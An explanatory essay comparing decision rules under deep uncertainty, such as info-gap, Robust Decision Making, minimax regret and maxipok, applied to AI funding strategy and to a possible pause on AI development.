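Ben-Haim makes the stronger claim that robust choices, though found without using probabilities, are often at least as likely as any other choice to reach the required result.

Ben-Haim's simplest example compares a familiar option, whose result is certain, with an untested one. If the familiar option meets the requirement, keeping it is sure to succeed. If it does not, keeping it is sure to fail, so the untested option cannot do worse. In either case, the chooser knows which option to prefer without knowing any odds. Ben-Haim extends the argument to cases in which both options are uncertain, and says it holds in many important situations but not all.

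He also points to evidence that foraging animals and investors in financial markets often behave as info-gap would recommend. If this were a bad strategy, competitors who made better bets would have driven them out. However, this evidence may not carry over to AI strategy, because an animal looks for food thousands of times and transformative AI will arrive only once.

In the timeline table the claim is true of three strategies. At q = 5.6, general capacity succeeds if p is at most 0.40, field-building if it is at most 0.53 and the split programme if it is at most 0.57. The split programme succeeds whenever either of the other two does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the funder believes about p. The crash programme is an exception because it succeeds only at high values of p. A funder who thought p was more likely to be above 0.66 than below 0.57 would consider it more likely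 to succeed than the split programme, despite its robustness of 0.

Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes a passage from a 2003 paper by Ben-Haim and Karsten Jeske that sounds much more cautious. It says that an analyst with an info-gap model "cannot probabilistically insure against the unknown contingencies". The two positions are consistent when one strategy succeeds everywhere that another does. In other cases, the analyst needs to know something about where the truth is likely to lie, and under severe uncertainty they may not know this.

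### Sprenger's assessment and the scale of error

Jan Sprenger, a philosopher of science, was more sympathetic to info-gap than Sniedovich. In a 2011 draft on environmental decisions, which Sniedovich quotes in another of the *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Sprenger praised info-gap for making robustness part of the model from the start. He also liked that scientists can use their single best model instead of combining many, which greatly simplifies the work in practice.

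Sprenger thought this simplicity was also a weakness. Much depends on whether the best model's estimate is reasonable, and that model may be badly biased. He was also unsure that the approach makes sense for non-linear systems such as the climate, where the conditions under which a policy succeeds can form irregular regions and make the robustness figures misleading. AI could pose the same problem, because if it speeds up its own development, a small error in estimating the strength of that effect could change the predicted arrival date by many years.

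He also complained that authors often do not discuss the scale on which they measure error, though it can affect the choice. Suppose the funder trusts the estimate of 0.3 but doubts the payoffs, needs a value of at least 5, and is choosing between field-building and general capacity. If both sets of payoffs could be wrong by the same percentage, field-building is far more robust, because it can lose 40 per cent of its value before falling below 5, while general capacity can lose only 12 per cent. But field-building depends on decades of growth, so the funder might think its payoffs could be off by four times as much. Dividing its 40 per cent margin by four gives about 10, which is less than general capacity's 12, so the funder chooses general capacity.

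Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma, and it was still his main example in *Info-Gap Theory*, a talk at Tufts University (Ben-Haim, 2024). A new policy looks better than the standard one but is less familiar, so it could go wrong in more ways. Info-gap lets the analyst assume that errors grow faster for the less familiar option, which seems sensible. But someone has to choose how much faster, and with a factor of three instead of four, the funder would have chosen field-building.

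Sprenger left it to scientists to decide whether info-gap suits a particular problem. In a 2010 abstract, he also argued that there is often no alternative to starting from a single model. Sniedovich called it naive to leave that decision to scientists, because he thought even senior info-gap researchers do not understand the theory's limits. He also criticized Sprenger for not mentioning the proof that info-gap is a form of maximin.

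### Robust satisficing as a rule of choice

Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as researchers use it in Robust Decision Making, the RAND method that tests strategies in many simulated futures. They leave info-gap aside. They consider whether robust satisficing is a good rule in principle, and argue that experience cannot yet show whether it is, because the methods are new and the policies will take decades to have their effects.

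Mogensen and Thorstad think the appeal of robustness comes from Lempert and colleagues' objection to expected value, that the best policy under one set of likelihoods may do badly under another. They extend the objection to rules that use a set of probabilities, which they picture as a committee whose members each hold a different probability. If a funder judges each strategy by its lowest expected value, the most pessimistic member decides. The Hurwicz rule adds the most optimistic member but still ignores everyone in between. The objection suggests that the funder should count how many members support each strategy.

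There are several ways to turn this into a rule:

- The funder could count the states in which a strategy does well enough. In the timeline table, general capacity is the only strategy worth at least 5 in both states. But if the threshold is 6, every strategy reaches it in exactly one state, and the rule cannot separate them.
- The funder could count the probabilities at which a strategy's expected value is high enough.
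- "Well enough" could mean a small regret, which is the usual definition in Robust Decision Making, or a result above a fixed threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small a regret has to be.

They compare counting probabilities with the domain criterion, an older rule that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Under his rule, the chooser considers every possible probability and picks the option that is best for the largest share of them. This is robust but does not involve satisficing. The table below applies both ideas to the timeline table, counting every p from 0 to 1 equally.

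| Strategy | Share of p at which it is the best | Worth at least 5 | Worth at least 5.6 | Worth at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 37.5% | 43% | 34% | 14% |
| Field-building | 50% | 58% | 53% | 42% |
| General capacity | 2.5% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Split programme | 10% | 67% | 57% | 33% |

Starr's rule favours field-building. When a threshold is added, the choices are the same as in the info-gap analysis: general capacity at a threshold of 5, the split programme at 5.6 and field-building at 7. But these choices are based on the whole range of p rather than on an estimate of 0.3, so Sniedovich's objection to local analysis does not apply.

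Mogensen and Thorstad defend the threshold by comparing the two rules to voting methods. Starr's rule works like plurality voting, in which each committee member votes for one favourite, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which members vote for every option they find acceptable. Plurality voting can split a majority between similar options. In their example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone, so the mix wins. If the ballot lists two versions of the mix, each gets 30 per cent and the tax wins. Under approval voting, most supporters of one mix would also approve of the other, so this would not happen.

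The same thing can happen to the funder. Suppose someone proposes a variant of field-building worth 1 in "soon" and 11.5 in "later". Under Starr's rule, field-building now has 33 per cent of the probabilities, the variant has 22 per cent, and the crash programme wins with 37.5 per cent. Adding a second slow programme leads the funder to choose the fastest one. With a fixed threshold, the variant does not affect the other strategies' scores. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters especially for policy, since one can divide any policy into any number of versions.

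This protection depends on the threshold being fixed. If "well enough" means a regret of at most 6, general capacity and the split programme both qualify in both states of the timeline table. Adding the emergency programme from the previous section raises the split programme's regret in "soon" to 7, so only general capacity qualifies. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the usual regret version. They recognise that officials may want choices that will not look foolish afterwards, but think it matters more that adding an option does not change whether the others qualify.

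They also argue that a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better than regret does. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but everyone's regret would be zero. Nick Bostrom's maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, uses a similar fixed threshold.

### Are the probabilities still there?

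One difficulty with counting probabilities is that the funder has to decide how much weight to give each one. The table above gives equal weight to equal ranges of p. If these weights are themselves probabilities, an argument from Savage shows that they can be combined into a single value, which here is 0.5, the average of p from 0 to 1. A funder who did not want to name a probability would then have named one anyway, and could maximise expected value with it. At p = 0.5, field-building and the split programme tie, which differs from what the threshold rule recommends with a threshold of 5.

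Mogensen and Thorstad offer defenders the reply that weights are probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is correct. Some philosophers hold that vague evidence calls for a vague opinion, which the whole set represents. On this view, no single member is the true one, so the share of members that support a strategy is not a probability.

They are not sure how many people this will convince. Researchers who use Robust Decision Making often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails for someone who counts states instead of probabilities, because exactly one state will turn out to be true. Most Robust Decision Making studies count futures, so the objection applies to the most common version of the method.

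One objection to satisficing is that a rule permitting any strategy that is good enough can permit a dominated one. For example, a strategy worth 6 in "soon" and 7 in "later" would dominate general capacity, but both would meet a threshold of 5 at every p. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as only a necessary condition, then using other considerations to choose among the strategies that pass, such as rejecting dominated ones.

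They think the strongest obstacle is that approval voting may not be the best alternative to plurality voting. A funder could instead combine the committee's views with a voting method that doesn't need a threshold. Their only firm conclusion is that the rule deserves more clarification and assessment. I think their argument supports robustness more than it supports satisficing. The case for counting many probabilities does not depend on a threshold, and the timeline table shows how much depends on where the funder sets it.

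### Info-gap and AI strategy

Info-gap does not seem to be an established tool for AI strategy. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, a page on the theory's website, lists applications that include engineering design, project management, conservation, medicine, economics, finance and homeland security, but not AI strategy. AI strategy is also missing from Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, a bibliography that includes work as recent as 2023 and covers topics as varied as legal proof, voting and quantum mechanics. Neither page is a complete record, so someone may have applied info-gap to AI strategy elsewhere. Mogensen and Thorstad mention AI as one of the long-term risks that make these questions important, but their worked example is about energy policy.

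Anyone who tried it would have to decide what the requirement applies to. In the timeline table, it applies to the difference a grant makes, which even a small funder can affect. A requirement about the world, such as keeping the risk of an AI takeover below 5 per cent, is closer to what people care about. But if the funder's best estimate of the risk is 10 per cent and no grant could lower it by more than a fraction of a percentage point, every strategy has a robustness of 0, so info-gap gives no reason to prefer one to another.

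## Robust Decision Making: testing AI strategies against many scenarios

Info-gap ranks the strategies the funder already has. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making, or RDM, also look for the conditions in which each strategy fails and then try to build a better one. The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war, which Lempert (2019) describes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*. During the Falklands War of 1982, while a British fleet spent two months sailing to the islands, sceptics challenged the supporters of these simulations to predict how the fighting would go. The supporters declined, saying the models existed to give insight. Lempert thinks the sceptics should instead have asked whether the models could help the British decide which forces to send.

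A model can show what would follow from a set of assumptions even if it cannot predict the future. In RDM, analysts run one model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and study all the results together.

### The steps of an analysis

The people involved in the decision start by agreeing on four lists:

- The uncertainties, meaning facts they cannot control, such as when transformative AI will arrive.
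- The options open to them.
- The relationships that turn an option and a set of facts into a result, usually in the form of a computer model.
- The measures by which they will judge the results.

Analysts then pick a range of values for each uncertainty. Each combination of values is one future, and they test every option in every future without yet having to judge which futures are likely. They score the results by regret or against a fixed standard, such as a required level of reliability.

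In the next step, scenario discovery, analysts search for the conditions that best separate an option's failures from its successes. A common algorithm starts with a box containing all the futures and trims thin slices from its sides, so that failures make up a growing share of the futures left inside. The analysts want a description short enough for people to discuss, even if it misses some failures or includes a few successes.

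Then they revise the option to handle those conditions, run it through the futures again and look for new conditions in which it fails. The revised option is often adaptive, meaning it includes actions to take now, signposts to watch and further actions to take if the signposts appear.

### Twenty-five futures for the timeline table

The funder can do a small version by hand. Suppose AI could arrive in 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 years, and a new research field could achieve 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the growth that the timeline table assumes. This gives 25 futures. Suppose also, for illustration, that each payoff changes linearly from its "soon" value at 5 years to its "later" value at 25. Weaker growth proportionally reduces both the payoff of field-building and the 6 points that field-building adds to the split programme. A strategy fails in any future where its regret is above 2.

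| Strategy | Futures passed, out of 25 | Main conditions of failure |
|---|---|---|
| General capacity | 17 | Arrival in 5 years, or late arrival with strong growth |
| Crash programme | 15 | Arrival in 20 years or more |
| Split programme | 12 | Arrival within 10 years |
| Field-building | 8 | Arrival within 10 years, or later arrival with weak growth |

General capacity does best, with eight failures. It fails in all five futures in which AI arrives in 5 years, and in three of the four that combine arrival in 20 or 25 years with growth of at least 75 per cent.

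The funder could now design an adaptive plan. It would put half the money into general capacity and hold the other half for two years. The second half would then go to a crash programme if the evidence showed that AI would arrive within ten years, and to field-building otherwise. Suppose that waiting reduces the value of the second half by a quarter. If the evidence is always right, the adaptive plan passes in 19 futures, including all five with the earliest arrival. Its new weakness is that it fails in late futures where the field does not grow at all. The funder might therefore add a second check, and move the money if a young field has not grown after a few years.

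The improvement depends on getting a warning. If the evidence never pointed to early arrival, the plan would fail in all ten futures where AI arrives within ten years and pass in only 9. It would also do worse than general capacity if waiting reduced the value by a third instead of a quarter, passing in 14 futures.

### A water plan for Southern California

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND helped the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing region of Southern California, to test its long-term plan. The 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent, but it did not consider climate change. In 2007, RAND and the agency tested the plan in 200 futures, which differed in climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency carried out its plans,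 among other things. The plan failed in about 120 of them, where failure meant that supplying water and covering shortages cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate.

Three of the six uncertainties explained the failures. The plan failed only if rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain soaking into the ground dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all at the same time. A planner who tested a few hand-picked futures could easily have missed this combination.

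RAND then tested a version that kept the plan's early actions but checked every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had passed a set limit, and responded if it had. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which cut them to 25. Adopting every improvement would have removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. The agency won support even from customers who doubted climate change, since they did not have to agree on a forecast.

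These failures occur in a model, and the account comes from the people who developed the method. Lempert acknowledges that researchers have done only limited evaluation of RDM, and that the cost of building models prevents many organisations from using it.

### Why RDM is a procedure and not a rule

The steps do not specify how to score the options. RDM studies usually count the futures in which an option has a small regret, but they have also used minimax regret and fixed standards. Lempert says that no measure of robustness is best in every case and that different measures can rank the same options differently. He treats the choice of measure as part of setting up the problem.

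The same 25 futures support three different grants, depending on the funder's criterion. If the funder sets a regret limit of 2, general capacity meets it in the most futures. If the funder counts the futures with a payoff of at least 6, the crash programme comes first with 10 and general capacity last with 5. If the funder minimises the largest regret, the split programme comes first.

Counting futures also gives each of them equal weight, which is the problem Mogensen and Thorstad raised. Analysts can wait to assign probabilities until scenario discovery has narrowed the uncertainties to the few that matter.

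In Lempert's main example, analysts compared a carbon tax with a combination of a carbon tax and subsidies for cleaner technology. They used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures. The tax alone did better only if climate damage was low, or if few obstacles slowed the spread of new technology. The analysts could then chart the better policy for each combination of the probability of high damage and the probability of serious obstacles. The combined policy was better over most of the chart, so people with quite different beliefs could support it. Finally, the analysts ran a computer search of the uncertainties they had left out and found no future that contradicted their conclusion.

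The funder choosing between general capacity and a crash programme only has to decide whether the chance of early arrival is higher than 0.625, the threshold found earlier.

### What an AI version would need

An RDM study of AI strategy could begin with four uncertainties: when transformative AI arrives, how fast it improves after that, how hard it is to align, and how closely rival companies and countries are racing. Five values for each would give 625 futures. The options might include funding for safety research, mandatory testing, tighter security at AI companies and limits on chip exports. Analysts could compare them on measures such as the risk of an AI takeover, the risk that a few people seize power, and the benefits lost through delay.

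The model's relationships would be the hardest part. The climate analysts kept only futures in which their model reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and they did not let technology spread faster than it ever had. AI planners have no such history to test a model against, so their model would have to rely on judgements about, say, how much an extra year of testing reduces the risk of takeover. An RDM study could show which judgements affect the choice of strategy, but not which are right.

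Several people have proposed such a study. Forum posts in 2023 sketched a simulation in which AI developers, governments and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. A search algorithm would look for policies that could not do better on one goal without doing worse on another, and analysts would then test those policies in tens of thousands of futures. The writer called the sketch rough and knew of no attempt to carry it out. In 2026, another forum post proposed open-source software that AI policy think tanks could adapt, or a consultancy to run the analyses for them. Its example was a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where the best response depends on what happens to the chip factories, how much the United States has stockpiled and how European governments react. The writer was not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance, and warned that think tanks using the same model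 might all make the same mistake.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what everyone should do if prevention fails. He presents RDM as an alternative to planning around disputed forecasts but does not run an analysis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM as one way for governments to choose which emergency capabilities to build. It suggests favouring capabilities that are useful in many futures or give cheap protection against the worst ones.

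No published RDM study of AI strategy seems to exist yet, but planners do have hand-written scenarios. For example, *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, from a collapse of interest in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test their plans. Five stories are much easier to discuss than 625 model runs, but they cannot show which combination of conditions makes a policy fail.

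### RAND's advice on AGI

RAND's April 2026 report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then advises on strategy. It defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

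The strategy chapter starts from a common argument that preparing too little for early AI is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody was ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrived in 2050 instead, the evaluators, technical staff and monitoring funded early would still be useful.

Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this argument. Money spent on speculative risks cannot be spent on present problems. Premature or badly designed regulation can favour large companies over small ones, concentrate power by making open-source development harder, and restrict defensive uses of AI. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Taken far enough, the argument for preparation would justify almost any precaution, because one can always point to a possible catastrophe.

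The two sides are partly discussing different actions. The first considers the cost of hiring evaluators and the second considers the cost of restrictive rules, so someone could accept both arguments by hiring the evaluators now and being slower to impose the rules.

Sarma and colleagues resolve the dispute in a similar way. They recommend that governments invest first in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination, because these are useful whether AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. Other strategies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AI arrives early, or waiting to see how it affects jobs if it arrives later. The researchers want decision-makers to state which timeline they are assuming and review that assumption as evidence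 comes in.

They also match the timing of action to the subject:

- Security and safety policy should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, even before anyone releases them. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.
- Support for research, computing infrastructure and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive.
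- Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need years to build the systems that would deliver it.

For security, they advise planning for the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building evaluation capacity too early. This is the same argument as before, but it is fairly convincing for this kind of spending.

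The report's summary gives examples of evidence that should make planners revise their assumptions about long timelines, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But the strategy chapter warns against letting such indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and exceeded benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Experts disagree about what a threshold means even as AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Sarma and colleagues therefore want these indicators to prompt a reassessment without committing anyone to a particular action.

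### Lists of "no regret" actions

Other people have also listed actions that are useful on any timeline. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a list of "no regret" actions in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2025). The list, which critics have quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at the leading AI companies.

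Testing and monitoring appear on both his list and RAND's. The investment in chips and power is more disputable. It helps AI companies, including his own, build more powerful systems, so someone who thinks faster progress raises the risk of takeover could regret it a great deal. RAND also lists support for computing infrastructure among the policies to continue regardless of timelines, to maintain American leadership in AI. An RDM study that included futures where racing is dangerous might find that this support fails in many of them.

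The label "no-regret" is also misleading if regret has its technical meaning. A no-regret strategy would have to be the best available in every state, and no strategy in the timeline table is. Even general capacity, which resembles the first items on both lists, has some regret in each state. Clark means only that an action does some good on any timeline.

Clark wrote that the four actions on his list would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived by 2027. He named three more that people might regret if it came later. Extreme security could make AI companies unpleasant to work in and slow them down. Mandatory third-party testing before release could slow development and cause a political backlash. Loud warnings about specific misuses could lead policymakers to ignore later warnings if those misuses did not happen, or could give someone the idea.

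A critic on the forum quoted Clark's remarks about the costs and took them as an argument against regulation. Another commenter posted more of the text and replied that Clark seemed to be taking the costly actions more seriously. The longer passage supports the second reading, although Clark did not commit to any of these actions.

### Can an adaptive plan include a hard choice?

This exchange illustrates a wider objection to robust strategies. If planners choose only actions that do well in every future, they may keep cheap measures that few people oppose and drop the expensive ones that would matter most in the worst future. General capacity, the safe choice in the timeline table, is not the best strategy in either state.

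The objection holds for plans that stay fixed. But even a modest list can be hard to carry out. Mengesha points out that everyone benefits when institutions can absorb a shock, while the costs fall on the companies that slow down or pay for standby capacity, so each company would prefer the others to pay. Companies also like to keep their triggers vague so that they can change course under competitive pressure.

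An adaptive plan can include a costly action and the condition for taking it. A government could write a law now that makes testing mandatory only if AI systems show a specified dangerous ability. People who expect early AI and people who doubt it could both support such a law, because they disagree about whether the condition will be met but agree on what to do if it is.

This works only if the signpost appears early enough. The second forum proposal warned that companies and governments may keep important information secret until it is time to act. The response must also be ready, which can take years of preparation, and people must act when the condition is met, even if acting has become expensive. The carbon tax study assumed that later legislatures would keep to the plan, and did not examine how to make them do so.

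Companies already use triggers. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds of dangerous capability that require stricter safeguards. A trigger can also loosen a policy, and he cites Anthropic's provision that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them.

He proposes a public register of response plans. A public authority would publish a set of possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, when, and what resources they would commit. A company might have to post a bond that it would lose if the trigger in its plan was met and it did nothing.

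This is a stronger commitment than Sarma and colleagues recommend, and the disagreement is partly about which mistake is worse. A firm commitment can force an expensive response to a false alarm, or one that no longer suits the circumstances, while a promise to reassess can delay action as the danger grows. The better choice depends on the time between the signal and the harm. If AI's effects on jobs appear over several years, governments can reassess as they go. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, a company may have only days to respond, so it would do better to decide in advance whether it will withhold the model.

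Both approaches need people who can tell when a threshold has been crossed. A testing law that takes effect in 2030 will achieve little if nobody has trained the testers, so the funder's spending on general capacity also pays for the ability to act on a trigger later.

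## What each rule recommends when alignment may be easy, hard or out of reach

A pause in building more powerful AI would sacrifice more than any other step an adaptive plan could include. Whether a government should want one depends largely on how hard it is to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If alignment is easy, a pause delays new medicines and economic growth for little gain. If nobody can solve it before very powerful systems arrive, a pause may be the only way to keep control of them.

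The table below lists illustrative payoffs for three strategies a government could choose. The government can let AI companies proceed at full speed, invest heavily in safety research while development continues a little more slowly, or stop development of more capable systems until researchers know how to align them.

| Strategy | Alignment easy | Alignment hard | Alignment out of reach in time |
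|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Invest heavily in safety | 95 | 50 | 0 |
| Pause | 80 | 60 | 40 |

"Out of reach in time" means that no amount of money would solve alignment before the systems arrived. The 40 stands for a world that has gone without advanced AI but can try again later. Payoffs in the timeline table measured the difference one grant made, but here they measure how well the whole future goes, because a government's choice could affect all of it.

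A government using maximin pauses, since 40 is the highest of the worst payoffs. Minimax regret leads to the same choice:

| Strategy | Easy | Hard | Out of reach | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Invest heavily in safety | 5 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Pause | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Under expected value, the choice depends on the probabilities. An optimist might put the chances that alignment is easy, hard or out of reach at 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. Investing is then worth 85, proceeding 81.8 and pausing 75.6. A pessimist who puts them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 should pause, since pausing is worth 66, investing 62.5 and proceeding 53. With a 20 per cent chance that alignment is hard, pausing beats investing once the chance that it is out of reach exceeds about 18 per cent.

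A government that finds both forecasts believable, along with everything between them, could choose the option with the highest minimum expected value. It would then pause, because the lowest expected value is 66 for pausing and 62.5 for investing. If it instead chose the option with the smallest maximum expected regret, it would invest, because the largest expected regret is 13.5 for investing and 16 for pausing.

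Under the Hurwicz rule, a government never invests, because proceeding has the same worst payoff and a higher best payoff. It pauses if its weight on the best case is below two-thirds and proceeds if the weight is higher.

### If the pause would not hold

The score of 40 depends on the pause working. If some country or company carried on developing AI in secret, pausing when alignment is out of reach would end in the same catastrophe as the other two strategies and would also score 0.

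| Rule | The pause holds | The pause fails when alignment is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, optimist | Invest | Invest |
| Expected value, pessimist | Pause | Invest |
| Maximin | Pause | All three tie |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Pause | Proceed |
| Minimax regret | Pause | Invest |
| Robust satisficing, at least 40 in the most states | Pause | Invest and pause tie |
| Info-gap, expected value of at least 60 | Pause | Invest |

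(The info-gap row starts from the optimist's probabilities and measures how much probability could move from "easy" to "out of reach" before a strategy missed 60.)

Maximin can't separate the strategies because each now has a worst payoff of 0. This happens whenever the same catastrophe is possible whatever the government does. One fix is to compare the second-worst payoffs, which again favours pausing, at 60 against 50 and 10 for the other strategies. The Hurwicz rule instead chooses too readily. Because the worst payoffs are equal, only the best ones matter, so a government that gives the best case any weight will proceed.

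Minimax regret still gives an answer, because a catastrophe that happens under every option adds nothing to the regret of any of them. The largest regret is 10 for investing now and 20 for pausing, so the government invests now.

Two officials who both use minimax regret and agree on every other number can still disagree about pausing if only one of them thinks a pause would hold. Since they already share a decision rule, they need to find out whether countries would comply, whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre, and whether researchers would make enough progress on alignment in the extra time.

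If pausing partly succeeded when alignment is out of reach, and was then worth between 0 and 40, the choice would depend on the exact value. A government using maximin would pause for any value above 0, one using minimax regret for any value above 20, and the pessimist using expected value for any value above 22.5.

The government could also list a pause that holds and a pause that fails as separate states. Minimax regret then again favours pausing, because investing has a regret of 40 if a pause would have held. Maximin still produces a tie. But if a failed pause were worse than no pause, with a payoff of −10, a government using maximin would reject pausing. Dominitz and Manski warn that the chosen action can vary markedly with the list of states, even when the options, the payoffs and the rule stay the same.

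### How high the stakes have to be

In the original table, the optimist prefers investing because, weighted by probability, it gains 10.2 points over pausing in the states where alignment is easy or hard. Pausing can make up that loss only when alignment is out of reach, to which the optimist gives a probability of 0.02. The optimist therefore switches to pausing once it gains more than 510 points over investing in that state, since 0.02 × 510 = 10.2. Above that figure, expected value, maximin and minimax regret all favour a pause.

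But 510 is more than five times the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the table. Someone who thinks extinction is bad because it loses a future worth 100 could not reach that number. To reach it, they would have to think losing control of AI is far worse than having no future at all.

The optimist could also switch to pausing if the loss from pausing is smaller than the table assumes. If pausing were only 3 points worse than investing when alignment is easy, instead of 15, it would have the higher expected value even with the original 40. Someone who gives equal weight to every future generation may well think that a few decades of delay do almost no harm, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today will think the harm much greater, because many of them would die while waiting.

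The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the second point of view in his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would raise this to about 1,400 by curing ageing. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

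This model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety improve over time, which usually makes a short wait worthwhile. A longer wait is best when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while waiting achieves little if progress is very slow. Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because researchers could then study that system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years.

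Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses expected-value calculations, some of which also allow for risk aversion. *Full speed ahead*, by the mathematician Haggstrom, calls the paper's position accelerationist and abhorrent. Much of the disagreement could be over whose lives count, since Bostrom set aside the interests of future generations. He notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best for future generations if they reduced the risk of extinction. In his introduction to the forum version of the paper, he also asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

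### Maxipok: maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom's maxipok rule takes this longer view. It maximises the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule is a form of satisficing with probabilities, because it treats any outcome that avoids such a catastrophe as acceptable.

If an acceptable outcome is one worth at least 40, the optimist's chance of reaching it is 80 per cent by proceeding, 98 per cent by investing and 100 per cent by pausing. Maxipok therefore favours pausing, although investing has a much higher expected value. The extra 2 percentage points of probability decide the choice, and the 15 points of value that pausing loses when alignment is easy do not affect it. If the threshold were 50, investing and pausing would tie at 98 per cent.

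Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against maxipok with a similar case. In it, terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone with a biological weapon this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without such a government, forming one guarantees 95, while not forming one has an expected value of 99. Someone following maxipok would still form the government. A global body strong enough to enforce a pause on AI could present the same trade-off.

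Maxipok and expected value would agree if futures came in only two kinds, nearly worthless and extremely good, and nobody could change how good the good ones were. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and considers three reasons for believing it:

- Any civilisation that survives in reasonable shape might eventually become close to the best one possible. But a permanent dictator could work out what was morally best and not care, or choose never to find out.
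- There might be an upper limit on value that many pleasant futures would nearly reach.
- The best uses of resources might be so much better than all others that only futures containing them would matter.

Forethought finds all three inadequate. It adds that groups with different values could divide the resources of the future, producing outcomes between the two extremes. Anyone unsure which moral view is right should also expect values in between.

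In reply, a commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* pointed out that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which cannot be true or false. On this view, critics should ask whether people do better by following it than by following another simple rule. This is a fair defence of using maxipok to choose between research projects that differ mainly in how much they reduce extinction risk. It is a weaker defence of using it to decide on a pause, which could change both that risk and the kind of society that survives.

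### Playing to your outs

Some people think catastrophe is so likely that comparing probabilities of success is discouraging. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested that they aim to "die with dignity", meaning to improve humanity's log odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counts for about as much as raising it from 33 to 50 per cent. Using log odds may help people stay motivated, but under expected value the second improvement is worth more than 160 times as much as the first.

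The forum post *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* borrows a different attitude from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as though they will draw one. Similarly, people working on AI risk would plan for the worlds in which effort can still succeed.

Under expected value, it is sound to ignore worlds where the choice of strategy makes no difference. If a pause would not hold, all three strategies score 0 when alignment is out of reach, so the pessimist can ignore that state. The chances of easy and hard alignment then become 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, and the order remains investing (78.1), pausing (72.5) and proceeding (66.3).

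If a pause would hold, ignoring the possibility that alignment is out of reach is a mistake. Investing in safety has a higher expected value than pausing when that state is left out, 78.1 to 72.5, but pausing is better when it is included, 66 to 62.5. Someone who ignores the state because "we are doomed there anyway" has overlooked pausing, the one strategy that would help there. If they also ignored the state where alignment is hard, they would proceed at full speed, even though investing in safety is worth 40 points more than proceeding in that state.

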